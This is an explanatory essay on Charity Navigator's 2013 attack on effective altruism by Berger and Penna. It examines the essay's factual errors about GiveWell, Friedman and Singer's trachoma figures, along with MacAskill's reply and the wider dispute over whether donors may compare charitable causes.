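# Charity Navigator's 2013 Essay Against Effective Altruism

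## Two ways of rating charities before the essay

On 25 November 2013, Ken Berger and Robert M. Penna published *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism* in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, a journal for people who run and fund nonprofits. Berger was president and chief executive of Charity Navigator, an American website that rates charities for donors. Penna had worked with it as an outside consultant since 2009. They urged donors to find the charities that do the best work in whatever field they care about, and they objected to a movement that ranks the fields themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in the same journal eight days later, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, which also gives the essay's date.

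Effective altruism is the project of using one's time and money to do as much good as possible, and the movement around that project. Berger and Penna mainly criticised one organisation within it, GiveWell. GiveWell and Charity Navigator are both charity evaluators, meaning organisations that rate or recommend charities for donors. They disagreed over what an evaluator may compare. A cause, in this debate, is a field of charitable work, such as malaria, the arts or guide dogs. Judging which of two malaria charities does better is a within-cause comparison, while judging whether a dollar does more good against malaria than in training guide dogs is a cross-cause comparison. Berger and Penna had campaigned for years for better comparison within causes, but they called comparison across causes moralistic.

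### Charity Navigator's stars

John P. Dugan, a pharmaceutical executive, founded Charity Navigator in 2001, and for its first decade it rated charities on their finances alone. *Charity Navigator 3.0* (Burns, Lara and colleagues, 2012), a report by Indiana University students who tested the organisation's planned new ratings, describes the system. Analysts took seven financial measures, mostly from Form 990, the tax return that American charities file. Four concerned efficiency: spending on programmes, on administration and on fundraising, and the cost of raising each dollar. The other three concerned the charity's capacity to keep going: growth in revenue, growth in programme spending, and working capital. From these measures, analysts gave each charity a score and up to four stars.

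The efficiency measures are related to the overhead ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to administration and fundraising rather than programmes. An evaluator can calculate this ratio cheaply for thousands of charities because they all file the same form. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the programmes work. A charity that puts 90 cents of each dollar into a useless training course scores better than one that puts 75 cents into a useful one.

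In September 2011 Charity Navigator added seventeen measures of accountability and transparency, and called the combined system CN 2.0. Twelve came from the charity's tax return, such as whether the board was independent, whether outside accountants had audited the books, and whether the charity had a conflict-of-interest policy. Raters took the other five from the charity's website, checking for items such as the names of board members and a privacy policy. Berger wrote in the *Nonprofit Quarterly* that about half of the rated charities had since changed how they operated. By then Charity Navigator covered roughly 6,100 charities, all with revenue above $1 million a year.

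None of this measured outcomes, meaning what a charity changes for the people it serves rather than what it spends or how busy it is. Charity Navigator planned to measure them with a third dimension, CN 3.0. In *Mission & Where We Are Headed*, a plan published in December 2012, it promised that results would count for the largest part of the total score. Raters would first judge how well a charity *reported* its results, then judge the results themselves once enough charities had published them. Charity Navigator put off the second step because the available evidence was poor. Reason's *Charity Navigator Revamps Ratings System to Evaluate Charities' Actual Results* quotes the organisation's concept note, which dismissed most charity reporting as "little more than promotional marketing".

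Trials of the rating tool confirmed this. Charity Navigator had already softened a first prototype because student testers found it too rigorous for what charities then published. The Indiana students used the second version to rate 90 charities that worked on homelessness, family services and social services, and two different students rated nearly every charity. Few of the charities published independent evaluations. The test for "constituent voice" opened by asking about feedback from the people a charity serves, and only 31 of 174 ratings got past that question. Both raters of the same charity agreed that it passed in only four cases. Burns and colleagues thought the tool was useful but the questions were too subjective, because different students reached different verdicts on the same charity.

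In September 2013, the accounting firm GRF CPAs & Advisors told readers of *Results Reporting* (2013) not to expect the new dimension in ratings before 2016. So when Berger and Penna's essay appeared, Charity Navigator's stars were still based on finances and governance. Donors could not use them to find out which of two homeless shelters got more people housed.

### Campaigners for measurement

Berger had been saying this in public. He had come to Charity Navigator in 2008 after almost thirty years in charities, including programmes for homeless and disabled people, according to HuffPost's *Ken Berger*. Penna had written a handbook on measuring outcomes. They set out their case with Steven H. Goldberg, another nonprofit consultant, in *The Battle for the Soul of the Nonprofit Sector* (Berger, Penna and Goldberg, 2010). They wrote that many nonprofits were "substituting wishful thinking for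 demonstrated impact". They laid much of the blame on funders, above all governments, which paid for services by the unit and so led charities to count meals served and children enrolled, without requiring anyone to show that the meals or classes changed anything.

They proposed asking every charity whether it designs and manages its work around target results, whether those targets are meaningful and verifiable, and whether it is reaching them and how it documents that. Donors could then treat a gift as a "social investment" and choose the better one. The article calls opponents apologists for the status quo.

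In 2010, Berger and colleagues wanted to compare organisations "within virtually any field of nonprofit endeavor". That limit matters for what came later, because it means the donor has already chosen a field and the evaluator only helps with the rest. They did not argue for the limit, and probably saw no need to, since nobody in that dispute was asking them to rank fields. But they also complained that money goes to things that do not work while things that do work go short, and that complaint does not obviously apply only within a field.

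A year later, in *Points of Contention* (Berger and Penna, 2011), they replied to Steven Lawry of Harvard's Hauser Center for Nonprofit Organizations, who had argued that funders' demand for assessment was crowding out managers' experience and judgement. They agreed that Western donors might well misread conditions abroad, that formal measures of impact were often hard to come by, and that managers' judgement was indispensable. But they rejected the claim that some work is too complex to measure. They had heard it since the early 1990s, along with claims that the problems were too intractable and the measurement too expensive, and they called these arguments excuses.

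The two men who would accuse effective altruists of cold logic had themselves been accused of much the same, which was odd but not inconsistent. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, attacked Charity Navigator's plan in an article also called *Charity Navigator 3.0*. He described the plan as the latest conquest of an "empire of empiricism". He cited a 2010 Hope Consulting survey of wealthier American donors, which found that only 35 percent did any research before giving, and that most of those used it to confirm a choice they had already made. Schambra estimated that 3 percent gave on the basis of charities' relative performance. The rest gave because a charity had helped them or their family, out of faith, or because a friend asked. Schambra thought these were good reasons. Following Tocqueville, he argued that local and personal giving teaches people to govern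 themselves, and that outcome measures leave out this social value.

Berger replied, using the same survey, that donors did not look for evidence of results because charities published so little of it, and that about 15 percent of donors seemed ready to give on that basis if they could. The survey cannot settle the point, because few donors would search for missing information whether or not they would have used it. Berger's own example was more persuasive. He wrote that of 117 cystic fibrosis clinics in the United States, seven kept patients alive into their fifties while the others got them into their thirties, and he attributed the difference to the seven clinics' relentless tracking of outcomes. "Where would you want your child to go?" he asked. The example is a strong argument for measurement, and it makes a comparison within a single cause, since every clinic treats the same disease.

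### GiveWell and its definition of effective altruism

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 for donors like themselves, who had no fixed cause and wanted the best opportunity they could find anywhere. They saw telling bad charities from merely good ones as a distraction. GiveWell has distinguished evaluators for such donors from two other kinds. One serves people who already have a charity in mind and want to look it up, so it needs to rate as many charities as possible. The other serves people who know the cause and want a recommendation within it.

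GiveWell's method followed from that aim. Jeff Kaufman's *Charity Navigator Pushing for Results* (2013) describes how GiveWell looked at the general evidence for a type of programme, then researched the particular charity that ran it. For the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, this means checking whether bed nets prevent malaria, then whether the charity gets nets to people who use them. GiveWell also estimated cost-effectiveness, the good done per unit of money, in terms such as dollars per case of blindness prevented. It also asked whether extra donations would lead to more of a given activity, which it called "room for more funding". This work is slow and expensive for each charity. Kaufman, a programmer active in the effective altruism movement, thought the method was fine for finding the very best charities but hopeless for rating the whole field, which was Charity Navigator's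 job.

GiveWell's blog post *Effective altruism*, published on 13 August 2013, defines the new movement as trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". According to GiveWell, it follows that effective altruists judge an action by its effect on the world and treat the giver's own satisfaction as secondary. They are also willing to revise any of their beliefs, and they take unconventional routes seriously, including "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. They try to spend their research time on questions that further work can answer.

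This definition implies openness to any cause, which conflicts with Charity Navigator's approach. An effective altruist does not commit to a cause in advance out of personal interest, because "one can do much more good working on some issues than on others". GiveWell knew the idea was unpopular. The advice it heard most often while exploring new causes was to "choose what you're passionate about", and it reported this as an objection to its own approach. It answered that effective altruists are passionate about doing the most good.

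One reader of the post immediately objected that GiveWell recommended no nutrition charity, for lack of data, even though malnutrition killed more people than AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis combined, according to the World Food Programme. Part of the answer is that GiveWell looks at what one more donation would add, given what everyone else already gives, and the largest problem may not be where it would add most. But that doesn't address the lack of data, because a method that demands good evidence will tend to favour causes where good evidence is easy to get. Karnofsky agreed in the comments that GiveWell had so far been very focused on measurable, short-term impact, and said it was working to change this through a project called GiveWell Labs.

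### Rivals on fair terms

Relations between GiveWell and Charity Navigator had started badly. On the last day of 2007, one of GiveWell's founders apologised on its blog for posing online as a stranger with a question. A reader replied that he was more bothered by the anonymous attacks on Charity Navigator, a more popular competitor. GiveWell was also scathing, under its own name, about donors who gave through Charity Navigator's site knowing only a charity's mission and its budget split, which GiveWell nicknamed the "Straw Ratio".

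In December 2009, Charity Navigator and GiveWell joined four other organisations in issuing a press release against choosing charities by overhead. *Efficient Charity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists all six. At the time, Berger wrote that the sector had to give up the idea that nonprofits are too complex to measure. GiveWell responded with *Kudos to Ken Berger* (2009), which praised him as the signatory with the most to lose, since his organisation had built its reputation on financial ratings. When a reader complained that GiveWell was going soft, Karnofsky replied that it still would not suggest any donor use Charity Navigator until the new system was running. In another comment, GiveWell called the existing ratings "near-useless".

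For a while the goodwill was mutual. Charity Navigator's plan of December 2012 named GiveWell among the organisations whose findings it might one day use in its own star ratings. Kaufman had written in *Give-Well and Deciding who to Give To* (2010) that tax forms could do little more than rule out the obviously bad charities, but when he read the description of CN 3.0 in June 2013 he was "kind of optimistic". He reasoned that if such an influential site rewarded charities for publishing results, more of them would publish, and everyone could evaluate them better. He also noticed that the two sites had become close in how much donors gave through them. In 2012 donors gave only 20 percent less through GiveWell's website than through Charity Navigator's, and in 2013, by GiveWell's count, they gave slightly more.

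The essay appeared five months after Kaufman's post. In it, Berger and Penna criticized GiveWell's blog and two other works. One was a 2013 TED talk, "The why and how of effective altruism", in which the philosopher Peter Singer compares the cost of a guide dog with the cost of curing blindness in poor countries. The other was *Reinventing Philanthropy: A Framework for More Effective Giving*, a book in which Eric Friedman, a long-time GiveWell supporter, asks donors to choose their causes as critically as their charities.

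## What the essay argues and how its examples hold up

Berger and Penna opened their essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by saying that Charity Navigator had always promoted the good part of effective altruism. It had told people to "give with their heads as well as their hearts", they wrote, and "zealots" had taken up this sound advice and spoiled it. They described an informed donor as someone who treats a gift as an investment, looks past slogans and emotional appeals, and uses facts to find the organisations doing the best work "in whatever field or cause area one chooses to support".

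Effective altruists compare the fields too, "weighing causes and beneficiaries against one another", and this is what Berger and Penna rejected. They called it "moralistic in the worst sense of the word". They also called it "charitable imperialism", by which they meant that my cause is just and yours is, more or less, a waste of resources. GiveWell came in for most of the blame because it had a popular website, recommended only a handful of charities, and seemed to them to imply that global health and nutrition were the only causes worth supporting. They then asked what would happen to seven kinds of work if everyone gave this way:

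1. help for people in need at home
2. advanced research on many diseases
3. new approaches that no one has tried
4. small and local charities
5. the arts, historic buildings and archives
6. volunteering by ordinary people, since most of the "worthy" work is overseas and needs a professional degree
7. careers in charities, since effective altruists might take lucrative jobs and donate the money, leaving it unclear who would run the charities they donate to

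Finally, they predicted that giving would become centralised, with experts and not individual donors deciding where the money goes.

Berger and Penna objected to ranking causes and to the short list of causes that GiveWell's ranking had produced, but not to measurement, which both men had promoted for years. The two objections are separate, because someone can rank causes and end up with a longer list. In *The why and how of effective altruism*, the TED talk that Berger and Penna attacked, Singer (2013) also sent his audience to a website that evaluated animal charities, and he mentioned effective altruists who worked on reducing the risk of human extinction.

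Friedman had once shared part of the complaint about GiveWell's list. In *Guest post from Eric Friedman*, which GiveWell published on its blog in 2011, he recalled thinking that GiveWell emphasised measurement too much and left out "unproven innovations", which is close to the third item on the list of harms. But he had also thought that GiveWell's method favoured small organisations with a single programme, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth item.

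The essay is scornful in tone. The authors use the movement's name once in the text, then say they will call it "defective altruism" from there on. They describe its logic as "so cold that even Mr. Spock would cringe" (Spock is the unemotional science officer in *Star Trek*) and its supporters as a "fringe" with a "bizarre" and "ridiculous" approach. Writers this scornful should get their examples right, but several of the examples in the essay are wrong.

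### Advice that GiveWell had turned down

Berger and Penna went through the advice they found in GiveWell's August 2013 post on effective altruism. They called some of it insulting and some of it banal, and wrote that it culminated in the prescription "Choose what you're passionate about."

GiveWell was rejecting other people's advice that donors follow their passion, but the essay treats the advice as GiveWell's own. The essay's next sentence depends on this error. In it, Berger and Penna accuse the movement of hypocrisy for telling donors to follow their passion and then admitting only the causes it was passionate about itself. Without that advice, there is no hypocrisy in a group openly ranking causes. The advice is much closer to Charity Navigator's own policy, which the essay describes as relying on users to make decisions that are best "for them and the causes they care about".

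The essay calls it insulting to advise people to think about what their actions do for the world and not about their own feelings. It quotes this advice almost accurately, but turns part of GiveWell's definition of effective altruism into a command. It also omits GiveWell's next point, that effective altruists can be passionate and can get emotional rewards from giving, so long as these are not the main purpose.

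### The Japanese tsunami

According to Berger and Penna, GiveWell's approach led to a "recommendation to not assist the victims of the Japanese Tsunami". GiveWell explained its reasoning in *Update on how to help Japan*, posted on 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake. For any disaster, GiveWell first asked whether the people in charge had requested more aid than others had already offered. In Japan they had requested very little. Ninety-one countries had offered help, and the government had accepted it from about fifteen, mostly search-and-rescue and medical teams. The Red Cross wrote in a bulletin of 12 March that the Japanese Red Cross did not need outside assistance and was not seeking funds.

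GiveWell concluded that the relief effort in Japan had no room for more funding. It reasoned that Japan was rich and well prepared and would do what was needed whether or not an American sent $50, so the $50 would end up paying for something else. GiveWell recommended Doctors Without Borders, which was working in Japan but refused donations earmarked for the country, because it wanted to reward the charity's honesty. For donors set on helping Japan, it suggested the Japanese Red Cross.

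Many readers were angry. Some said that Japanese officials would not ask for help outright even if they needed it, and one called the advice reckless with half a million people homeless. On 24 March GiveWell (2011) replied that its recommendation "is not to refrain from giving". It expected Japan to fund relief and recovery in full, but said donations might still increase "restitution", meaning payments to people for what they had lost. It also reported that a director at the Japanese Red Cross had told a journalist that reports of the organisation not wanting money were untrue and that "we need lots of money". GiveWell said it was less confident than before, but kept its advice.

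GiveWell returned to the question in *Revisiting the 2011 Japan disaster relief effort* (2012), which reports that the Japanese Red Cross gave out about $4.2 billion in cash. The Red Cross also had a recovery budget of about $676 million and spent 49 percent of it on sets of six household appliances for some 130,000 households. It listed only about $5.6 million under emergency headings, though GiveWell allowed that it might have had a separate emergency budget. GiveWell took all this as support for its view. The evidence is weaker than that, as GiveWell partly conceded, because a family that has lost its house needs a refrigerator, and buying one could reasonably count as recovery.

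So Berger and Penna were partly right, because a donor who took GiveWell's first choice would mostly have paid for relief in other countries. But they left out GiveWell's reason, which was a factual judgement about what extra money would do in Japan, and the option for people who wanted to help Japan anyway. They also wrote that GiveWell "discourages support for disaster relief in general", but in the headline of its March 2011 post GiveWell recommended Doctors Without Borders "to promote better disaster relief in general". The charge still has some basis, because GiveWell had judged relief after the Haiti earthquake and the 2004 Asian tsunami less cost-effective than everyday aid to poor countries, though it thought that disasters with less publicity might be different.

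### Friedman's two hospitals

The essay was fair to treat Friedman as GiveWell's ally. In October 2013, GiveWell (2013) recommended his book and praised its "issue-agnostic giving", meaning giving without a prior commitment to a cause. Readers of the Stanford Social Innovation Review were discussing an excerpt from the book by 31 October, almost four weeks before the essay appeared.

In that excerpt from *Reinventing Philanthropy*, Friedman (2013) compares two sick children. Sabrina, an American with leukaemia, was responding well to treatment through St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, which charged her family nothing. Domingos, eight months old, died of malaria at the provincial hospital in Malanje, Angola, which had no oxygen tank or surgeon available. A $10 mosquito net would probably have kept him from falling ill.

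Berger and Penna write that Friedman "concludes" from this that he would "probably also be very angry at the donors" who keep funding St. Jude. They end the quotation with "Why are [the patients of St. Jude] so much more worthy of life…?", leaving out his last two words, "than mine". In this passage, Friedman is imagining himself as a parent in Malanje whose child is dying. Just before it, he imagines being the parent of a child with cancer, who would be "eternally thankful" to St. Jude's donors. He then writes that a donor is neither parent and has to choose from a greater distance. Without "than mine", the imagined parent's grief reads like Friedman's own judgment of other donors.

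Berger and Penna also accused Friedman of presuming that St. Jude's donors are callous. But he wrote that these donors deserve credit for saving Sabrina, that they "certainly didn't kill Domingos", and that donors are not at fault when helping one person leaves others without help. Berger and Penna claimed that his case rested on "nothing other than a decidedly skewed morality", but he also noted that St. Jude cost nearly $1.8 million a day to run and treated about 260 patients a day, and asked whether the same money would save more lives in Malanje or elsewhere. His figures come to roughly $6,900 per patient per day, which is a poor guide to the cost of saving a child because it includes research that may help children who are never treated at the hospital. Friedman left his question open, but it was about results, and Berger and Penna wanted donors to ask that kind of question of any two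 charities in the same field.

They could have found better evidence for their charge of moralism in *Why philanthropy needs reinventing*, an opinion piece Friedman published that July (Friedman, 2013). He wrote that "not every donor is equally deserving of praise" and that the highest public praise should go to those with the most altruistic motives. He added that if philanthropy is about helping people in need, giving to causes one has personal ties to should count as "failed philanthropy". A supporter of a local opera house could reasonably feel insulted by that. Friedman also called most charity evaluators virtually useless because they rated charities on their finances.

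Two more of the essay's examples come from elsewhere in Friedman's book. The descriptions here rely on Berger and Penna's account and have not been checked against his text. In the first, Friedman asks readers to imagine picking a friend's birthday present at random in a shopping mall instead of finding something the friend would like. Donors, he suggests, should take the same care. Berger and Penna reply that an effective altruist would give the friend nothing and "scour the planet" for whoever most needed a present. Their joke has a point, because the analogy holds the recipient fixed and so supports choosing carefully within a cause but not choosing between causes. The reply still misses Friedman's position. In his 2011 guest post, he argued that friendships and personal interests should come second *if* the purpose of a gift is mainly to help others, and few people buy birthday presents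 for that reason.

The second example is a sentence that Berger and Penna cut short: "Though not necessarily morally superior to do-gooders, do-besters may be intellectually superior …". They added the italics to the last two words and stopped at the ellipsis, so a reader cannot tell in what way do-besters were supposed to be superior. According to *Philanthropists Are Giving Ineffectively*, a review by the philanthropic advisory firm Excellence in Giving, Friedman uses "do-gooders" for people who give to causes that move them and "do-besters" for people who look for the greatest need and the most effective response to it. Even if the missing words softened it, the sentence would sound conceited, and it is the strongest support the essay offers for the word "elitist" in its title.

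Berger and Penna used the sentence to support their prediction that experts would take over. Friedman did think most donors should rely on experts. The review quotes his answer to the objection that do-best giving takes too much work: "Get someone else to do the hard work." After giving around $80,000 over three years to Freedom from Hunger, a charity whose staff had become his friends, he decided that GiveWell was better at choosing charities than he was. In 2010 he gave about $31,000 to a GiveWell fund to distribute as it saw fit. But he made that decision himself and could have reversed it the next year. Donors who consult Charity Navigator's stars also leave part of the work to someone else, though they still choose the cause.

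In the essay's last quotation from him, Friedman says that putting together all the pieces of the do-bester puzzle is "impossible", and Berger and Penna reply that they "could not agree more". Excellence in Giving quotes him as calling perfect giving a vision that donors "can try to make progress toward, but will never truly achieve". He was conceding that the ideal is unreachable without conceding that it is wrong.

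### Two thousand people cured

Singer told his TED audience that training a guide dog and its new owner costs about $40,000, while curing someone blinded by trachoma in a developing country costs between $20 and $50. He said the money spent on one dog could therefore cure "between 400 and 2,000 people". At those costs the range is actually 800 to 2,000, since curing only 400 people would mean spending $100 on each. Berger and Penna quoted only the 2,000. They called the comparison a "Sophie's Choice", after the novel in which a mother must decide which of her two children will live.

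Singer took the comparison from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) imagines a budget of $40,000 "to fight blindness" and calculates that spending it on a guide dog wastes about 99.95 percent of its possible value. Described this way, both options serve the same cause, so Berger and Penna's own rule would allow a donor to compare them. The comparison is between causes only if guide dogs count as a separate cause. Ord warned that the example was unrealistic because health budgets can seldom be moved between rich and poor countries.

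The medical claim is wrong. Trachoma is an infection that can eventually turn the eyelids inward, so that the lashes scrape the eye with every blink. Surgeons can correct the eyelid, which relieves the pain and lowers the risk of going blind. They cannot bring back sight that trachoma has destroyed. The blunt warning in GiveWell's *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* dates from January 2009: treating the two numbers as equal is "plain wrong". Some patients would never have gone blind, and in some studies the condition returned after 40 to 60 percent of operations. The cost of preventing one case is therefore

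cost per surgery ÷ (share of patients who would otherwise go blind × share of surgeries that last).

GiveWell estimated that a surgery costs $20 to $60 and assumed that half of surgeries last. Preventing one case of blindness then costs $80 to $240 if half the patients would otherwise go blind, and $800 to $2,400 if only one in twenty would. Nobody had measured this share, so Karnofsky estimated it from global totals. About 10 million people had inturned lashes and 1 to 3 million were blind from trachoma, which suggested a share of 10 to 30 percent. With half of surgeries lasting, it would take 6 to 20 surgeries to prevent one case, at a cost between $120 (6 surgeries at $20) and $1,200 (20 surgeries at $60). By this estimate, one guide dog costs as much as preventing 33 to 333 cases of blindness. GiveWell cautioned that the ratio of surgeries to cases could be far off in either direction.

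The 2,000 figure went on circulating for years. In *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a contributor to an online forum for effective altruists compared Singer's claim with GiveWell's old post and complained that people who used the example to advertise GiveWell had not read what GiveWell wrote. A physician specialising in infectious diseases, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, thought this too harsh. She traced his figure to a study that put surgery at $7.14 per eye in 2001, with a 77 percent success rate, or about $18.50 for two eyes. The operation is for people at a late stage of the disease, and an eye surgeon who had treated such patients in Ghana told her that they always go blind. She preferred to allow for several operations per case and was comfortable with about $100, or 400 cases per guide dog, which is only slightly better than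 the top of GiveWell's range. She added that she had not checked whether any charity actually did the work at that price. One surgeon's experience is weak evidence, but Karnofsky's division of global totals was also rough, and the contributor came to agree with her.

Singer replied in the discussion, "Regrettably, I misspoke". He should have said "preventing", and he thought he might have slipped because he used to talk about cataracts, which surgeons can cure. He also thought the point would be just as strong with 400 people, or even 40. GiveWell had just published a rough estimate of $1,000 for each severe visual impairment that cataract surgery reverses, so the price of one guide dog would cover 40 people, and Singer offered this comparison as a fallback. Others disliked the example whatever the number, because it required a blind person to give something up. Singer answered that anyone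 who thinks blindness is a disadvantage should prefer sparing 400 people from it to helping one person cope with it a little better.

Most effective altruists have since dropped the guide dog comparison. Jeff Kaufman explains in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023) that nobody had produced a high-quality evaluation of a charity offering eye surgery, so people persuaded by the comparison had no obvious place to donate. The nearest option was vitamin A supplements, which prevented a case of blindness for about $3,000, or 13 cases for the price of one guide dog. GiveWell recommended the supplements mainly because they save children's lives.

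Berger and Penna repeated without question the claim that $40,000 could cure 2,000 people of blindness. The blog they were criticising had published a correction almost five years earlier. The claim counted operations as cures, which is the same mistake as counting meals served, and they had been attacking that mistake in other charities since 2010. If they had caught the error, they could have shown that a leading effective altruist had overstated his best-known example several times over, perhaps sixtyfold. But they would still have had to explain why a donor who wants to help blind people should pay for one guide dog when the same money might keep 33 people from losing their sight.

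## The replies and the argument over comparing causes

In his reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, William MacAskill defended comparing causes. He had founded Giving What We Can with Ord, so Berger and Penna were attacking his own work. He did not address the essay's factual mistakes or discuss the tsunami, Friedman's two hospitals, or the price of a guide dog.

### The burning building and the e-mail

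MacAskill began by imagining a lone passer-by who finds a building on fire. A family of five is trapped in a bedroom, and a painting worth $20,000 is next door, in a garage that belongs to an art museum. The passer-by can probably save only the family or the painting. MacAskill wrote that someone who chose the painting out of a passion for the arts would deserve moral criticism. He then asked how this differs from giving $20,000 to an art gallery when a charity could save several strangers' lives with the same money. The fire is more vivid, but he did not think vividness could make a moral difference.

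MacAskill had also e-mailed Berger and Penna to ask what they meant. By his account, they told him this was essentially their position: "It's impossible to weigh one person's interests against another", and so it is never true that helping one person matters more than helping someone else. The wording appears to be MacAskill's, and given the word "essentially", they may have had reservations that he did not report.

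MacAskill called this a remarkably strong claim. Anyone who believes it has to deny that the family's interest in staying alive outweighs museumgoers' interest in seeing one more painting. They also have to object to much more than effective altruism, because policymakers, healthcare providers and distributors of foreign aid weigh people's interests against each other all the time. Triage nurses in an emergency room send patients with life-threatening conditions straight to a doctor, make moderate cases wait and send minor ones home. He asked whether triage, too, was logic to make Mr. Spock cringe.

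He added that effective altruists typically give everyone's interests equal weight. They would spend money on curing one person's pneumonia rather than another's mild headache, and on curing ten people of blindness rather than one. But he allowed that some choices are too hard, and that someone who could save either a spouse or a child from a fire might reasonably say there is no correct answer. He thought donors should still make the easier comparisons, because even those would do a great deal of good.

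### Weighing one person against another

Berger and Penna probably did not consistently hold the position in the e-mail. They had written that St. Jude and the hospital in Malanje were both worth supporting "if they both provide life-saving results". That applies one standard, saving lives, to two hospitals that they treated as different causes.

Comparisons within a cause also weigh one person against another. Suppose two homeless shelters each ask for $100,000, and one would get 40 people into permanent housing while the other would get 25. A donor who picks the first shelter because it would house more people has put the interests of those 40 ahead of the interests of 25 others. Berger wrote, in a passage that GiveWell quoted with approval in 2009, that whether charities are effective is "life or death for many of those we serve". His question about cystic fibrosis clinics made the weighing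 easy to miss because it asked parents to think of their own child, which meant comparing two possible futures for one child, while a donor deciding which clinic to fund has to compare different children.

The same problem, again within a single cause, appears in an objection from the head of Oxfam GB that Chappell (2023) discusses in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*. The Oxfam head feared that effective altruism would exclude the people who most need help. Schooling costs more per child in South Sudan than in Bangladesh, so a charity that always went where schooling was cheapest would abandon the South Sudanese children. Chappell, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, replies that a charity with a limited budget leaves some children out whatever it does. If it could teach 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. One can reject his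 answer and give extra weight to the worst-off children, but that also means weighing some children's interests against others'. So Berger and Penna could not avoid such comparisons by telling donors to stay within education.

They could have made a better argument. Benefits within a cause are often of one kind, so a donor can count them. To compare housing with opera, the donor also has to decide how many performances are worth one person's home, and the evidence doesn't settle that. This is a good reason for caution about some cross-cause comparisons, but it doesn't support a rule against all of them. St. Jude and the hospital in Malanje both treat children who might otherwise die. Even two shelters may be hard to compare if one gives 500 people a bed for the night and the other gives 20 people a permanent home.

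MacAskill's fire is a good answer to the claim that no comparison is ever possible, but it is a weaker guide to giving because donors are rarely in the passer-by's position. The passer-by can see the family and knows what a rescue will achieve, whereas a donor relies on a charity's plans and someone else's estimates. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity that GiveWell had ranked first since late 2011, had received over $12 million in two years and spent about $1 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013). A donor who gave it $20,000 in 2012 may well have saved nobody by the time MacAskill wrote. Such uncertainty lowers the expected value of a gift, sometimes by a lot. The reduction would have to be enormous to make one more painting a better use of the money, but a much smaller one could favour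 a well-run local clinic.

The fire example also leaves out personal ties. Few people would blame a father who saved his own child before two strangers. William Schambra, who had earlier attacked Charity Navigator's plan to measure results, made a broader version of this objection when he contrasted effective altruism with "philanthrolocalism", the view that people should give close to home. Front Porch Republic's *Philanthrolocalism vs. Effective Altruism* (2014) quotes his view that people learn to care about others only in small local communities, where neighbours have claims on each other. If he is right, donors who neglect their neighbours to help strangers may weaken the habit that makes people give at all. But this argument shows at most that some giving should be local. Chappell suggests a compromise in which people first meet their special obligations, so long as these are limited,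 and then do as much good as they can. He also notes that some would think it indecent to neglect the greater plight of the global poor, whatever people owe their neighbours.

Donors may also disagree about what is valuable. Lim, in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, points out that effective altruists describe their project as open to many moral views. He argues that they therefore cannot call supporters of a guide-dog charity misguided, because those supporters may start from other values. His argument applies to donors who do hold other values, but not to a donor who wants to spare as many people as possible from blindness and has never checked the costs.

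### The donor's right to choose

MacAskill thought that Berger and Penna sometimes retreated to a weaker claim, that some outcomes are better than others but nobody has any business saying so. He saw this most clearly in a comment Penna had posted under the essay. Penna appealed to freedom of conscience, which he called deeply embedded in American values. On choosing a cause, he wrote that "such a decision is for no one other than the individual to make". He also thought it was no one's role to tell other people that their cause was not worthy.

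MacAskill agreed that some choices are nobody else's business, and gave sexual preference as his example, since two people who choose to sleep together affect no one else. But over a lifetime of giving, he wrote, a donor who picks one cause over another may let tens or hundreds of people die in exchange for an extra opera performance or the rescue of several stray dogs. He added that operas and stray dogs were still good uses of money, and that he was only saying there were better ones.

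Penna confused freedom from coercion with freedom from criticism. A donor's right to choose means that nobody may force the choice or take the money. It does not protect the donor from hearing that the choice was poor, any more than freedom of religion protects a believer from argument. GiveWell could publish a list, but it could not make anyone follow it. Berger and Penna did not respect freedom from criticism themselves, since they told effective altruists, who had also made a choice of conscience, that their approach was ridiculous.

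Still, criticising donors is a little odd. A woman who gives $1,000 to a guide-dog charity has done more for other people than a neighbour who spends $1,000 on a holiday, yet a reader of MacAskill's reply might think that she, not the neighbour, needed correcting. If no one is obliged to give the money away, it is unclear why giving it to the wrong charity should attract more blame than keeping it. Penna's comment is most persuasive as a complaint about this blame.

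Chappell accepts much of this complaint but still ranks causes. When someone goes beyond what duty requires, he argues, some options may still be better than others, and the donor has a reason to pick the best. He thinks other people generally have no standing to criticise a donor for supporting an excellent cause that falls short of the best one, though he makes an exception for extremely wasteful choices. But he also notes that giving more money costs the donor something, which is an excuse for not doing it, while giving the same money to a better charity usually costs nothing extra.

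Some effective altruists already gave similar advice. In *Is there such a thing as "bad" charity?*, published by Singer's organisation, The Life You Can Save, Rachel Elizabeth Maley describes showing his TED talk to a friend, who warned her that the guide-dog comparison would upset people. Maley had moved her own annual gift from the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights group, to charities in developing countries, but had not rushed to tell her gay friends to do the same. She writes that she would never admonish anyone for paying for guide dogs.

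MacAskill's burning building example doesn't fit well with his milder claim, later in the same reply, that some causes are better uses of money than others. He wrote that the person who saves the painting deserves moral criticism, then asked how that person differed morally from someone who donates to a gallery. If there is no such difference, the gallery's donor deserves criticism too, which is what Berger and Penna meant by moralistic. The milder claim was enough to defend comparing causes without the example.

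### The charge of coldness

Singer, Friedman and the staff of GiveWell do not seem to have published replies to the essay. But Holden Karnofsky had answered the charge of coldness three months before Berger and Penna made it. In *Excited altruism*, which GiveWell published in August 2013, he wrote that critics imagined effective altruists suppressing a passion for particular causes for the sake of reason. He said he had no such passion to suppress. He was excited by finding important problems that other funders had neglected, and he would struggle to stay interested in a cause if he could do more good elsewhere. He didn't regard leaving finance to start GiveWell as a sacrifice, since he and Hassenfeld enjoyed the new work more.

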